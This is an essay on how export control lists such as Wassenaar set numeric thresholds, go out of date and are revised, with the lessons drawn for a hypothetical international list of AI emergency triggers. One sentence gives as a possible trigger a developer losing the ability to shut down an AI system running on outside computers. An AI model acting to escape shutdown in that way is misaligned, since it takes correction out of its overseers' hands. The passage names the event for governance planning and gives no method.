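# Keeping technical control lists up to date, and the lessons for AI emergency triggers

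## What control lists are and how their numbers go out of date

A control list is an agreed list of goods, software, technology or chemicals whose export or production is subject to licensing, declaration or inspection. Governments use such lists to slow the spread of weapons without stopping ordinary trade. This is hard because most of the items are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. Thiodiglycol is used to make both ballpoint pen ink and mustard gas. High-power lasers can weld car bodies or bring down drones. The states that write a list therefore have to specify which lasers and chemicals they mean, and for most equipment they do this with numbers. Those numbers reflect the technology of the year the states agreed on them.

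### Four lists

Three of the lists considered here belong to export control regimes, which are informal groups of states that coordinate their national export rules. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and a very wide range of dual-use goods. It succeeded COCOM, a committee of 17 states that restricted sales to communist countries until March 1994. *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes the regime as a voluntary association with no treaty and so no formal means of enforcing compliance.

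The Australia Group deals with chemical and biological weapons. It began in 1985, after a United Nations investigation of chemical attacks in the Iran–Iraq war found that some of the ingredients and equipment had come from Western states (Brockmann, *The Australia Group at 40*, 2025). The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covers rockets, drones and the parts and materials that go into them.

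The fourth list has a different legal basis, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is a treaty that bans chemical weapons. Its three schedules name the chemicals that member states must declare and open to inspection.

In the table, "consensus" means that a change passes only if no member objects. Under a "silence procedure", a proposal takes effect unless a member objects before a deadline. The "plenary" is the meeting where a regime's members make decisions.

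| List | Purpose | Founded | Members | Legal force | How a change passes | Regular meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Prevent destabilising build-ups of conventional arms and dual-use goods | 1995–96 | 42 states | Voluntary, no treaty | Consensus | Plenary, usually each December |
| Australia Group | Keep exports from contributing to chemical and biological weapons | 1985 | 42 states and the EU | Informal, no treaty | Consensus, occasionally through a silence procedure | Yearly plenary, usually with one further meeting |
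| MTCR | Limit the spread of missiles and drones able to deliver weapons of mass destruction | 1987 | 35 states | Informal, no treaty | Consensus | Plenary, usually yearly |
| Chemical Weapons Convention schedules | Verify the ban on chemical weapons | Signed 1993, in force 1997 | 193 states | Binding treaty | Silence procedure; after an objection the members' conference decides, by two-thirds if consensus fails | Yearly conference |

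A regime's list does not legally bind exporters until a member state writes it into its own law. The EU does this for all its members at once, in an annex that draws on all four lists and the Nuclear Suppliers Group's, a further regime's list for nuclear goods. The 2025 annex, part of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), takes up about 250 pages of the EU's Official Journal.

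### The parts of an entry

Entry 3A001.e.1.b of that edition covers "'Secondary cells' having an 'energy density' exceeding 350 Wh/kg at 20 °C". In the code, the 3 stands for electronics, the A for equipment and components, and 001 falls in the block of numbers that the EU uses for Wassenaar items.

The item is the secondary cell, commonly called a rechargeable battery cell. Technical notes under the entry define a cell as an electrochemical device that has a positive electrode, a negative electrode and an electrolyte, and that supplies electrical energy. A cell is "secondary" if it is designed to be charged by an external electrical source.

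The parameter, the measurable property on which the entry turns, is energy density. The notes fix how to calculate it:

energy density (Wh/kg) = nominal voltage (V) × nominal capacity (Ah) ÷ mass (kg)

When a manufacturer does not state a capacity, the notes give a second formula. The exporter squares the nominal voltage, multiplies by the cell's discharge time in hours, and divides by the load resistance in ohms and by the mass. Two people with the same data sheet should therefore reach the same figure.

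The threshold is the value at which the entry begins to apply, here anything above 350 Wh/kg. A hypothetical cell of 3.7 volts and 10 ampere-hours that weighs 100 grams stores 37 watt-hours, or 370 Wh/kg, so under the 2025 edition its maker would have needed a licence to export it from the EU. The National Law Review (2026), a legal news publication, reports that the edition in force since 20 November 2026 covers rechargeable cells only above 500 Wh/kg, a rise of 43 per cent. The entry no longer covers the hypothetical cell, which would have to weigh less than 74 grams, with the same voltage and capacity, to be covered again.

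The last part is the exemption note, which reads in the 2025 edition, "3A001.e.1. does not control batteries, including single-cell batteries." A finished battery is therefore exempt even though the entry controls the cell inside it. An exporter could try to use this exemption to avoid the controls by putting a casing around each cell. A general note at the front of the annex addresses the export of uncontrolled goods to get round the controls, where a controlled component is the principal element of the goods and can feasibly be removed. Even for an entry this short, a licensing official has to judge how far the general note limits an express exemption. The general note lists quantity, value and know-how as factors to weigh.

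A control list should define how to measure a quantity as carefully as it sets the limit, because otherwise any sale could lead to a dispute over whether the limit applies. The main missile limits cover systems that can carry 500 kg over 300 km, and the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) takes several paragraphs to define "range". For a rocket, it is the distance covered on the trajectory that takes it farthest, with full tanks, in a standard atmosphere and without wind. Operational restrictions do not count, so a maker cannot take a rocket off the list by promising to fly it shorter distances.

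The chemical schedules list substances, or families of substances with a common structure, without using performance figures. Because a chemical does not improve from year to year, the schedules can go out of date mainly when new chemicals appear. Equipment lists can go out of date both when new products appear and when the products they already describe steadily improve.

### Covering too much and covering too little

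Over-coverage arises when a threshold stays fixed while ordinary products pass it, so that an entry written for rare, militarily useful equipment comes to cover things that factories buy routinely. Limits on computer speed are the best-known example, but the November 2026 edition of the EU list contains more recent ones. For one common class of industrial laser (continuous-wave, single-mode, at wavelengths of 975 to 1,150 nanometres), the general limit on output power rose from 1 to 2 kilowatts. For the related class of multimode lasers, the limit had been 2 kilowatts, or 1 kilowatt if the laser turned more than 18 per cent of its electricity into light. It is now 3 kilowatts regardless of efficiency. The efficiency parameter went out of date along with the power limit, presumably because high efficiency no longer marks out a special laser.

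The laser revision also raised the threshold selectively. Single-mode lasers with a very narrow spread of frequencies, below 40 GHz, are still controlled above 500 watts, and a new entry covers those between 40 and 100 GHz above 1.5 kilowatts. A plausible reason for treating them separately is that engineers can combine narrow-band beams into one stronger beam. States can thus relax a threshold and still control the part of the market that worries them, if they can find a second parameter that identifies it.

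Sometimes a whole entry becomes obsolete. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) records that members deleted entries for certain temperature sensors and for underwater vision and light systems, which they now consider to have no military significance.

The opposite failure is under-coverage, where no entry describes a new technology and anyone may export it. The usual remedy is to add an entry, but an entry needs a parameter, and Brockmann points out that the technical characteristics that could serve as parameters in an emerging field are often still changing quickly. An entry with a number fixed too early may cover the wrong machine. Disagreement can also keep a technology off a list after everyone has noticed it. Quantum computers are the clearest recent example. NTI records that the Wassenaar plenary of December 2024 took note of national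 controls on them after members had failed to reach consensus, at a time when Russia was reportedly blocking controls on emerging technologies. The EU added quantum computers to its list in 2025, in a series of entries of its own.

An existing threshold can also leave out items that should be controlled. The Australia Group now controls automated machines that build DNA and RNA chains longer than 500 bases, down from 1,500. This change went in the opposite direction from the battery and laser changes, so revision can involve lowering numbers as well as raising them to keep up with the market.

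Over-coverage mostly harms exporters, who face paperwork and delays and lose orders to competitors in other countries. Their customers wait longer, and licensing officials spend time on harmless cases that they could have spent on suspicious ones. General authorisations reduce these burdens somewhat by giving EU exporters standing permission to ship many listed items to partners such as Japan or the United States. Under-coverage harms the states and populations against whom someone might use the uncontrolled item. If some governments then impose their own controls, their exporters are also at a disadvantage, because they need a licence for sales that foreign rivals can make freely.

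This difference probably affects which mistakes get corrected. Over-coverage produces licence applications that officials almost always approve, and the companies filing them have an obvious interest in complaining. A government may learn of under-coverage only from intelligence, a seized shipment or the weapon itself, because exporters don't apply for licences for items that aren't controlled. A reviewer who relied on licensing data and industry comments would therefore see over-coverage far more easily than under-coverage.

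### Catch-all rules, and why states keep lists anyway

A catch-all is a rule that covers unlisted items because of their intended use or the risk they pose. Under Article 4 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which is typical, an exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if the national authority has told it that the item may be intended for weapons of mass destruction or missiles to deliver them, or for a military use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter that knows of such a use must report it to the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. The Australia Group's guidelines also contain catch-all provisions.

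A catch-all has no thresholds to go out of date, but states would have difficulty relying on it alone because it depends on somebody knowing or suspecting what the buyer intends. A seller of pumps or chips often has no idea, and a buyer with a weapons programme has a strong reason to lie. A seller can check a product against a list using only its data sheet.

Lists also help governments treat the same item in the same way. National catch-alls vary enough that the European Commission publishes the measures individual EU states have imposed under Article 4, in *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026). A common list gives exporters in every member state the same starting point, and other laws can refer to it. For instance, EU sanctions ban the sale to Russia of dual-use goods on the EU list, so adding an item to the list extends that ban as well as the licence requirement. Brockmann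 notes that the Australia Group publishes the factors its members weigh when they consider an item for listing, which lets non-member states anticipate additions to some degree.

Brockmann nonetheless wants the group to explain the limits of lists more openly and to put more weight on other controls for know-how shared by e-mail or in conversation. That seems right. A catch-all can make up for a list that is a year or two behind, at least where the authorities have good information about buyers. It can't correct a list that covers too much, because it can only add items to those already controlled.

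### What an AI emergency trigger list would be

An AI emergency trigger list would be an agreed list of AI events or measured values that oblige a state to notify other states. Some entries could have the same parts as the battery entry. For example, the item might be a training run, the parameter might be its training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model), and the threshold might be an agreed number of operations. Runs that pose no plausible danger might be exempt. Other entries might name an event without a number, such as a developer losing the ability to shut down an AI system that is running on outside computers.

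A trigger list differs from an export list mainly in timing, because it requires a message after an event rather than a licence before a transaction. An exporter who is unsure whether a cell falls under 3A001 can hold the shipment and ask, and the worst result is usually a late delivery. A government that is unsure whether an event meets a trigger cannot pause the event, which may be getting worse while its lawyers read the definition. Of the four existing lists, the chemical schedules are the most like a trigger list, since they require states to declare activities as well as restrict trade, but those declarations are made on a regular calendar, not in response to emergencies.

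An outdated trigger would therefore cause different problems from an outdated export control entry. If it covered too much, governments would exchange notices about routine events, and recipients might eventually stop reading them closely. Officials can approve harmless exports when they review licence applications, but an alarm has already had some effect by the time anyone judges it to be false. If a trigger covered too little, other states would learn of an emergency late, or from the news.

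The name could be confused with the older "Trigger List" of nuclear goods maintained by the Zangger Committee, a group of nuclear supplier states. The Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2025), a digest of export control news, notes a new consolidated version of that list of 21 November 2025. Exporting goods on the list triggers a requirement for international safeguards on the nuclear material involved. The list is not used to notify anyone of an emergency.

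As of December 2026, no international list of AI emergency triggers is publicly known. Several jurisdictions' laws set AI thresholds, but these chiefly place duties on developers. National export controls are also beginning to define AI technologies numerically. In October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to a national catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, according to the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). One proposed entry covers systems that detect AI-generated media with at least 98 per cent accuracy and recall (the share of such media that the system finds). The entry has an item, two parameters and a threshold for each, but it would require exporters to get a licence from the Chinese government and would not oblige any state to warn another.

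## Judging when a threshold needs changing, from the history of computer limits

The Wassenaar limit on computer speed shows how often a number on a control list may have to change. Members put the limit on its present scale in December 2005 and raised it seven times over the next 16 years. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that keeps the American control list, issues rules to write each plenary's changes into US law and explains many of the changes. Its explanations give one government's reasons for decisions made jointly by about 40, so they may leave out arguments that mattered more to other members.

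### Replacing a measure that had stopped working

The old limit used a measure called Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), stated in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). To find a computer's CTP, an exporter first worked out how many operations each of its computing elements could perform per second. The exporter then multiplied each rate by a factor for word length, the number of bits in the numbers that the element processes:

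word-length factor = 1/3 + (word length in bits ÷ 96)

The factor was 1 for 64-bit numbers and 1/2 for 16-bit numbers. Finally, the exporter added up the elements, counting the fastest in full and the others in part.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) explained, in the rule that replaced CTP, that the measure no longer ranked computers by their importance to national security. US officials considered 64-bit arithmetic the most meaningful test of a high-performance computer, but cheap processors had acquired multimedia instructions that handle several short numbers at once, which raised their CTP scores. Suppose an element can perform either one 64-bit operation or four 16-bit operations in the same time. It scores 1 × 1 = 1 on long numbers and 4 × 1/2 = 2 on short ones. The exporter had to use the higher score, which is twice what the element's 64-bit performance justifies and matches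 the bureau's estimate of the largest overstatement.

CTP also failed to separate ordinary machines from unusual ones. Vector computers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, were special orders with the greatest military value. A collection of cheap processors could reach the same CTP and do less useful work. A constant in the formula probably made this worse. For elements that did not share memory, the discount depended partly on the speed of the links between them, but any link of 20 megabytes per second or faster earned the maximum credit. By 2006 the main US computer entry covered external interconnection equipment only above 1.25 gigabytes per second, more than 60 times the speed that earned maximum credit, and a secondary US entry for lesser computer equipment started at 80 megabytes per second. A reviewer who looked only at the threshold would have missed this outdated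 constant.

Replacing the measure took much longer than changing a number usually does. Critics had suggested alternatives since 1999, from counting processors to formulas that included memory and link speeds. According to the bureau, these all raised problems of definition or required more confidential data from manufacturers. US departments reviewed the question in 2004. A proposed new limit went to a Wassenaar meeting in April 2005, and members agreed on it that December.

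The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), counts only additions and multiplications of numbers at least 64 bits long. For each processor, the exporter multiplies the number of these operations per clock cycle by the number of cycles per second, which gives a rate R. The exporter then weights the rates and adds them:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

The weight W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The result is in Weighted TeraFLOPS (WT), or trillions of weighted operations per second.

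Suppose a computer has 100 processors working as one system, each running at 2.5 billion cycles per second and performing four operations per cycle. Each processor performs 10 billion operations per second, so together they perform 1 trillion. The computer's APP is 0.3 WT with ordinary processors and 0.9 WT with vector processors. The first APP limit was 0.75 WT, so only the vector machine would have exceeded it.

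The weight of 0.3 was a rough approximation, based on how ordinary machines performed compared with vector machines across a range of applications. APP also does not count calculations on short numbers, and recent chip controls use a separate measure, Total Processing Performance (TPP).

The two scales had no fixed conversion rate. The main limit went from 190,000 MTOPS to 0.75 WT. For some lesser limits in US law, officials found a chip whose CTP matched the old number, calculated its APP and rounded up. This turned a limit of 12,000 MTOPS into 0.003 WT and a limit of 28,000 MTOPS into 0.002 WT, so the higher limit became the lower one. Anyone who changes the measure in an entry should therefore expect to set the threshold afresh.

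### How often the limit moved

The table lists each APP limit and the year members agreed to it. The last column shows how long the limit would take to double at that step's rate of increase.

| Agreed in December | Limit (WT) | Years since previous change | Multiple of previous limit | Doubling time for the step (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 0.75 | – | – | – |
| 2009 | 1.5 | 4 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
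| 2011 | 3.0 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2013 | 8.0 | 2 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 2015 | 12.5 | 2 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 2016 | 16 | 1 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 2017 | 29 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 2021 | 70 | 4 | 2.4 | 3.1 |

The stated reasons changed little over these years. According to the Federal Register's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* (2011), the 2009 change was meant to keep leading-edge computers under control while releasing older ones. The 2011 change followed the arrival of chips with eight cores, or processing units. Two leading manufacturers had announced such chips in spring 2010, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2012) expected computer makers to adopt them quickly, as they had adopted four-core chips in 2009. Makers could then exceed the old limit without redesigning their systems. The Bureau's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2014) attributes the next change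 to continued progress in multi-core chips and to greater 64-bit capacity in each core.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation, Removal of Foreign National Review Requirements* (2016) records another rise. The bureau's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2016 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2017) gives the resulting limit as 12.5 WT and explains the increase to 16 WT as a response to incremental improvements in processors. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2017 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2018), also from the bureau, revised the computer entry again. Members raised the limit from 29 to 70 WT in 2021, according to the bureau's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023). The series ends with the 2021 agreement, and members may have changed the limit since.

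Seven changes in 16 years make an average gap of 2.3 years, though the gaps ranged from one year to four. The limit rose 93-fold overall, which gives a doubling time of:

16 ÷ log₂(70 ÷ 0.75) = 16 ÷ 6.54 ≈ 2.4 years

This estimate depends on when the period ends. A calculation made just before the 2021 plenary, when the limit was still 29 WT, would have given 3.0 years.

Moore's Law, a common yardstick for hardware growth, holds that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Sixteen years of growth at that pace gives a factor of 256, which would have raised the limit to 192 WT instead of 70. By this measure, the limit became somewhat stricter over the period. But transistor counts are only a loose guide to 64-bit speed, and a better comparison would use the APP of the fastest ordinary servers in each year. The bureau mentions such servers in its explanations but doesn't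 give a yearly series. The limit therefore seems to have risen at roughly the pace of the hardware, perhaps a little more slowly.

The definition of APP also changed. In 2011 members added a note requiring exporters to count all processors and accelerators operating simultaneously on the same piece of silicon. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) reports a larger change from the 2014 plenary, which limited the calculation for multi-processor machines to processors that share memory. Before then, exporters also had to add up separate groups of processors and memory joined by specially designed hardware. After the change, a machine of that kind could have a lower APP without being physically altered. The limit stayed at 8.0 WT that year, so the table does not show this relaxation.

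Control limits can change because of policy as well as technology. Until 1998 the US control level for computers was 260 MTOPS, and by 2005 it was 190,000, a rise of about 730 times. Hardware that doubled in performance every two years would have improved by a factor of 11 to 16 over those seven or eight years. Most of the rise must have come from deliberately relaxing the limit or from correcting limits that were already far too low.

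Other limits on the same list change much more slowly. The limit on rechargeable battery cells rose from 250 to 300 Wh/kg in 2011 and to 350 in 2015, a total increase of 40 per cent. Over the same plenaries, the computer limit rose from 1.5 to 12.5 WT, more than eightfold. A single review interval for the whole list would therefore be too long for some entries or needlessly short for others.

### Room for growth or frequent small steps

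Members raised the limit from 29 WT in 2021 with servers that have 32 processor sockets in mind. These servers were already close to the old limit, and the Bureau of Industry and Security reports that the same designs would probably exceed it with processors from 2022 or soon after. Demand for large database servers was growing in banking, healthcare, genetic research and fraud detection. Members chose 70 WT to leave room for "a few years' growth" before the next adjustment.

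The APP formula shows what this margin means for a chip maker. With ordinary processors, a 32-socket server reaches 29 WT when each socket performs about 3 trillion 64-bit operations per second. It reaches 70 WT at about 7.3 trillion. The time this buys depends on how quickly the chips improve:

years of margin = doubling time × log₂(new limit ÷ fastest ordinary product)

If the fastest ordinary servers were just reaching 29 WT in December 2021, the margin would be about three years if performance doubled every 2.4 years, and two and a half years if it doubled every two. The members' "few years" would then have ended between mid-2024 and early 2025.

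The changes of 2015 to 2017 show the alternative, as three plenaries in a row raised the limit. The step from 12.5 to 16 WT equalled less than nine months of growth at a two-year doubling time. In the United States, where the law requires 60 days' notice to Congress, the 16 WT limit took effect on 25 September 2017. Members agreed on 29 WT that December, so exporters and officials had gone through a full revision for a limit that the regime replaced within about three months.

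Small steps have the advantage of keeping the limit close to the most capable machines. After a large step, a buyer can obtain any new machine up to the higher limit without a licence under that entry, even if it is more than twice as fast as anything on sale when members agreed the change. Members accept this period of under-coverage in exchange for fewer revisions. Whether it matters depends on how much harm a buyer could do with a machine between the old and new limits.

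On balance, larger steps seem better suited to a regime that decides by consensus, because a small step is useful only if the next one arrives on time, and no member can guarantee that. A reasonable minimum is a margin that lasts until the next review is likely to take effect in national law. If reviews are annual and national implementation takes another year, the margin should cover two years, which means a factor of two for a parameter that doubles every two years. The steps of 2009, 2011, 2013 and 2021 all meet that standard. The smaller steps of 2015 and 2016 each lasted only a year, but the 1.8-fold step of 2017 lasted four, so step size doesn't fully explain how long a threshold lasts.

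### Signs that an entry is out of date

A control is often relaxed because of foreign availability, which means that the item is readily supplied by states outside the regime. When US officials set the first APP limit, they considered Chinese computer clusters built from ordinary parts, which already ranked among the world's 500 fastest systems. In 2021 Wassenaar members deleted an entry for fluorinated silicone fluids after market research indicated that, over the previous two decades, non-member countries had developed or obtained the expertise to make them. A member country can also act on foreign availability before the regime does. In May 2015 the United States allowed a licence exception for certain plasma etching equipment used to make chips, because an assessment had found equivalent equipment in China. Wassenaar members agreed to delete the entry for that equipment in December.

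Mass-market use is a related sign, and officials can find it without studying foreign suppliers. In 2011 members deleted an entry for fault-tolerant computers, which keep working when a part fails. The Bureau of Industry and Security notes that fault tolerance was once a speciality of military aerospace and telecommunications but had become commonplace. Members also deleted an entry for one kind of equipment that deposits thin films on chips, because its buyers overwhelmingly made consumer products. The entry was also flawed because the list had never covered other kinds of deposition equipment.

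Civil technical standards may give the earliest warning, because companies publish and adopt them before products built to those standards become common. One entry covered technology for telecommunications equipment with a total transfer rate above 50 gigabits per second. Industry standards ratified in 2010 exceeded that rate, and members raised the limit to 120 gigabits in 2011 and to 560 in 2014. After two large increases in three years, members might reasonably have asked whether the control still served a purpose. They deleted it in 2016 because the technology was broadly available in all leading technology countries.

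An obsolete measure is harder to notice, because the threshold may still look sensible. CTP is the clearest case, but machine tools provide others. The list stated their accuracy according to a 1988 international standard, which the standards body replaced in 2006. Members adopted the new version in 2011, and a limit of 6 micrometres became 4.5. The lower number mainly reflected the change in test method, so a reader comparing the two editions of the list could mistake it for a tighter control. In 2014 members replaced positioning accuracy with repeatability along one direction of travel. The old measure depended on how a maker compensated for errors, which the Bureau of Industry and Security saw as a possible loophole.

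Some numbers go out of date because officials update one entry and forget another that depends on it. US law once exempted controlled computers of up to 500 MTOPS from a notice to Congress. After 1998 no controlled computer was that slow, yet officials repeatedly overlooked the exemption and removed it only in 2006. Similarly, when the United States raised its main limit for battery cells to 350 Wh/kg in September 2016, it left a related national entry at 300. Neither entry covered cells between the two figures until the Bureau of Industry and Security corrected the second entry in October 2018. A reviewer should search the whole list, and the laws that refer to it, for every copy of a number.

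Most of these signs reveal over-coverage. Under-coverage tends to appear when a close relative of a controlled item falls outside the wording. Before 2011, for instance, the list covered devices for intercepting mobile phone traffic only if the devices were designed for military use or could break codes. Members then added an entry for the rest. In 2013 they closed a possible loophole for data recorders that received digital signals from another device instead of converting the signals themselves. To find such gaps, a reviewer has to compare the entry with products that can be exported without a licence.

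An entry that isn't tied to a rising number can escape notice for a long time. When Wassenaar members established their list in 1996, they included technical data on four industrial processes for making metal parts. The parameters stayed the same until members agreed in December 2021 to delete the entry. By then manufacturers were using the processes for ordinary products such as golf clubs and cars. The entry lasted 25 years, but the bureau does not say when the processes became common, so it is unclear for how much of that time the control was unnecessary.

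A computer maker can see when its next model will exceed a limit and has a reason to ask for a change in advance. Nothing similar happens when a control describes a process, because the process crosses no threshold as it spreads through industry. After the 2017 plenary, officials added quotation marks around the name of one of the four processes, "hot isostatic densification", but members did not agree to remove the text until four years later. If the entry had been set to lapse on a fixed date unless members renewed it, they would have had to consider whether it was still needed.

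Licence statistics can help, but they need careful interpretation. US officials expected the switch to APP to cut applications for high-performance computers by about 90 per cent, or six applications over six months, which suggests that the old limit already covered ordinary machines. They expected the increases in 2016 and 2021 to have no effect on the number of applications, because the limit was keeping pace with technology. A lack of applications can also mean that the product has no market. For example, the bureau had received no applications in the past year for one type of machine tool whose entry members deleted in 2016.

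### Counting revised entries

The number of US list entries revised after each plenary is a rough measure of how active the regime has been. The bureau's rules revised 28 entries to carry out the decisions of 2011, 42 for 2014, 58 for 2015, 50 for 2016, 50 for 2017 and 16 for 2021. They revised the computer entry each time except for 2014.

The counts mix very different kinds of change, so the fall from 50 to 16 may be less significant than it looks. One of the 42 revisions for 2014 removed a comma. Several of those for 2015 only put quotation marks around defined terms such as "laser", and one of the 16 for 2021 added a hyphen. Editorial changes can far outnumber substantive ones. In December 2007, Wassenaar members agreed to more than 2,000 revisions from a task force on editorial issues.

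The 2021 figure also leaves out four new controls from the same plenary, which the United States had enacted separately in August 2022. An entry counts once no matter how much of it changes. The entry that contains the battery limit, for example, also covers microwave amplifiers, signal converters and many other components, each with its own thresholds. The US rules sometimes include purely national amendments, so a count based on them does not exactly match the number of Wassenaar decisions.

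A better indicator would count only changed threshold values and items that members added or deleted, and would list changes of test method separately. Publishing the year members last reviewed the substance of each entry next to it would also be useful. For the process data, this would have let anyone see that the last such review might well have been in 1996.

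## Agreeing changes by consensus in the Wassenaar Arrangement

Officials who know that a number is out of date still need every other member of the Wassenaar Arrangement to accept a new one. The Arrangement has grown from 33 founding states to 42, according to *General Debate Statement* (Molnár, 2026), a speech by the head of its small Vienna secretariat.

### From proposal to published list

A proposal starts in a national government. Officials gather evidence that an entry is missing or out of date, and much of it has to come from companies, which know what they are about to sell. The computer limit of 70 WT, for instance, was based on a forecast of server performance. The government then drafts the wording, including the parameters, thresholds and notes, and submits it to the other members.

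Specialists from the member states discuss the text in the Experts Group, which deals with the lists, while a separate General Working Group deals with policy. NTI describes both as subsidiary bodies that prepare recommendations for the plenary. The technical work runs through much of the year. The proposal for a new computer limit went to a meeting in April 2005, and Brockmann and Héau's *The multilateral export control regimes* cites a report of an October 2023 expert group meeting.

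Most of the agreed changes are small. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) describes changes from December 2019 that affected 22 entries on the US control list. Members exempted shotguns for slaughtering domestic animals. They accepted equivalent standards recognised by any member in place of an American body-armour standard. They also widened an exemption for encryption in short-range wireless networks by removing its limits on range and number of connections.

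The plenary meets around the start of December and approves the proposals that have already reached consensus. It has little time to redraft technical text, since the 2023 plenary lasted one day and those of 2024 and 2025 lasted two days each. The chair then issues a public statement, which in 2024 and 2025 came out on the last day of the meeting.

The regime also publishes the complete lists and a summary of changes, though drafting may continue after that. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2015) records three editorial corrections in February 2015 and another in March to lists that members had approved in December 2014. Members undertook in the Arrangement's 1996 founding document to control every item on the lists, and a government that had started copying the December text into its own law would have had to check it again.

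### How members argue about the listing criteria

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018) gives the official criteria for dual-use items, which date from 1994, before the regime existed, and which members amended in 2004 and 2005. An item should be a "major or key" element in a country's own development, production, use or enhancement of military capabilities. A footnote ties "military capabilities" to the regime's separate Munitions List, which covers weapons and other military goods. Members should then evaluate the item against four more criteria.

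One consideration is whether an item is available outside the member states. Supporters of a control try to show that only members make the item, and opponents try to find a supplier elsewhere. China often matters most, because it has a large electronics industry and isn't a member. Evidence of an outside supplier can keep an item off the list or justify deleting it years later, as it did with plasma etching equipment.

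Members also consider whether governments can control the export effectively. This is easier to show for a large machine that has to be shipped than for software or know-how that can be emailed. An opponent of controlling an item might also argue that too many shops sell it for licensing officials to track.

Another criterion is whether members can write a clear and objective specification. The energy density of a battery cell meets it easily. An entry on technology for "hollow" fan blades in jet engines did not, because nobody had defined "hollow" or given it a threshold. Manufacturers later developed lightweight blades containing metal foam or honeycomb, and it became unclear whether the entry covered them. Members rewrote the entry in 2019. According to Evans (2009), in *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, international cooperation on export controls depends on three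 assumptions: that states can define the controlled items, know whom to direct the controls against, and control transfers of technology.

Under the remaining criterion, an item that another regime controls should not normally qualify, unless additional coverage proves necessary or the two regimes have different concerns. An opponent can therefore suggest that a rocket part belongs with the Missile Technology Control Regime, and the proposer can answer that the part also matters for conventional weapons, which are outside that regime's purpose.

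The criteria have no weights and no pass mark, so a member can accept all the evidence and still object. They also leave out how fast a technology is changing, so a proposal can satisfy every criterion even if its threshold will be obsolete in two years.

Members can place listed items that need closer attention on a Sensitive List. These should be key elements directly related to advanced conventional military capabilities whose spread could significantly undermine the regime's aims. The list should exclude general commercial materials and components. A Very Sensitive List, drawn from the Sensitive List, covers elements essential to the most advanced capabilities. These items carry reporting requirements so that member countries can inform one another of transactions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. These lists are the closest thing in the regime to an AI emergency trigger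 list, although the reports cover trade rather than dangerous events.

### What the consensus rule does to a proposal

A simple calculation shows how membership size matters. If each of n members had the same independent probability p of objecting, then:

probability that a proposal passes = (1 − p)ⁿ

If each member independently had a 2 per cent chance of objecting, a proposal would pass 71 per cent of the time among 17 states (the size of COCOM), 51 per cent among 33 and 43 per cent among 42. Real objections are not independent, and governments usually talk to one another before deciding, so these figures only illustrate that consensus becomes harder as membership grows, not how much harder.

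A proposer who expects an objection can narrow the text by dropping an item, raising a threshold or adding an exemption. Narrowing sometimes improves an entry. In 2019 members added a composition requirement and a stiffness parameter to the control on ceramic fibres, because the old wording covered many fibres that were unsuitable for demanding high-temperature uses. But narrowing can also produce an entry that everyone accepts because it covers very little. Outsiders can rarely tell which has happened because they see only the agreed text, not the drafts.

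A member state might also withhold its agreement to one change until it gets support for another. This seems likely because the same governments negotiate many entries every year, but there is little public evidence of particular bargains.

If neither approach works, the proposer can bring the text back the following year. A state that keeps objecting has a veto in practice and doesn't have to defend its position in public. The consensus rule also applies to admitting new members. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* quotes a European Commission report that one participating country had blocked Albania's accession. The Commission did not name the country.

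One member's objection is enough to stop an amendment to the Wassenaar control lists, though members cannot veto another state's decision to adopt a control nationally. NTI's profile is misleading when it contrasts Wassenaar with COCOM by saying that Wassenaar has no veto over list revisions.

### Time lost to the calendar and time lost to objections

A slow revision may be the result of the yearly timetable, of disagreement, or of both. The time from noticing a problem to agreeing on a change is roughly:

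months to agreement = wait for the next round of proposals + months from submission to plenary + 12 × number of plenaries missed through objections

Suppose proposals arrive in April and the plenary meets in December, as happened with the new computer limit in 2005. An official who notices a problem just before the April deadline waits eight months for a decision, and one who notices it just after waits 20. The average wait is 14 months, even if nobody objects.

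According to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, adding a new technology to the control lists can take up to three years. On the assumptions above, the calendar could account for at most 20 of those 36 months. The rest would have to come from objections or from slow drafting before submission.

Cancelled meetings can also delay changes. The regime cancelled all its planned meetings in 2020 because of COVID-19 and left the 2019 lists in force, so every pending proposal waited another year, whatever its merits. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022), the 2022 plenary was the first since 2019, so members must have agreed the changes of December 2021, including the 70 WT computer limit, without the usual plenary meeting. This suggests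 that they could approve uncontested changes sooner by deciding on them between plenaries. More frequent decisions would help much less when one state is determined to block a proposal.

### The intrusion software entry

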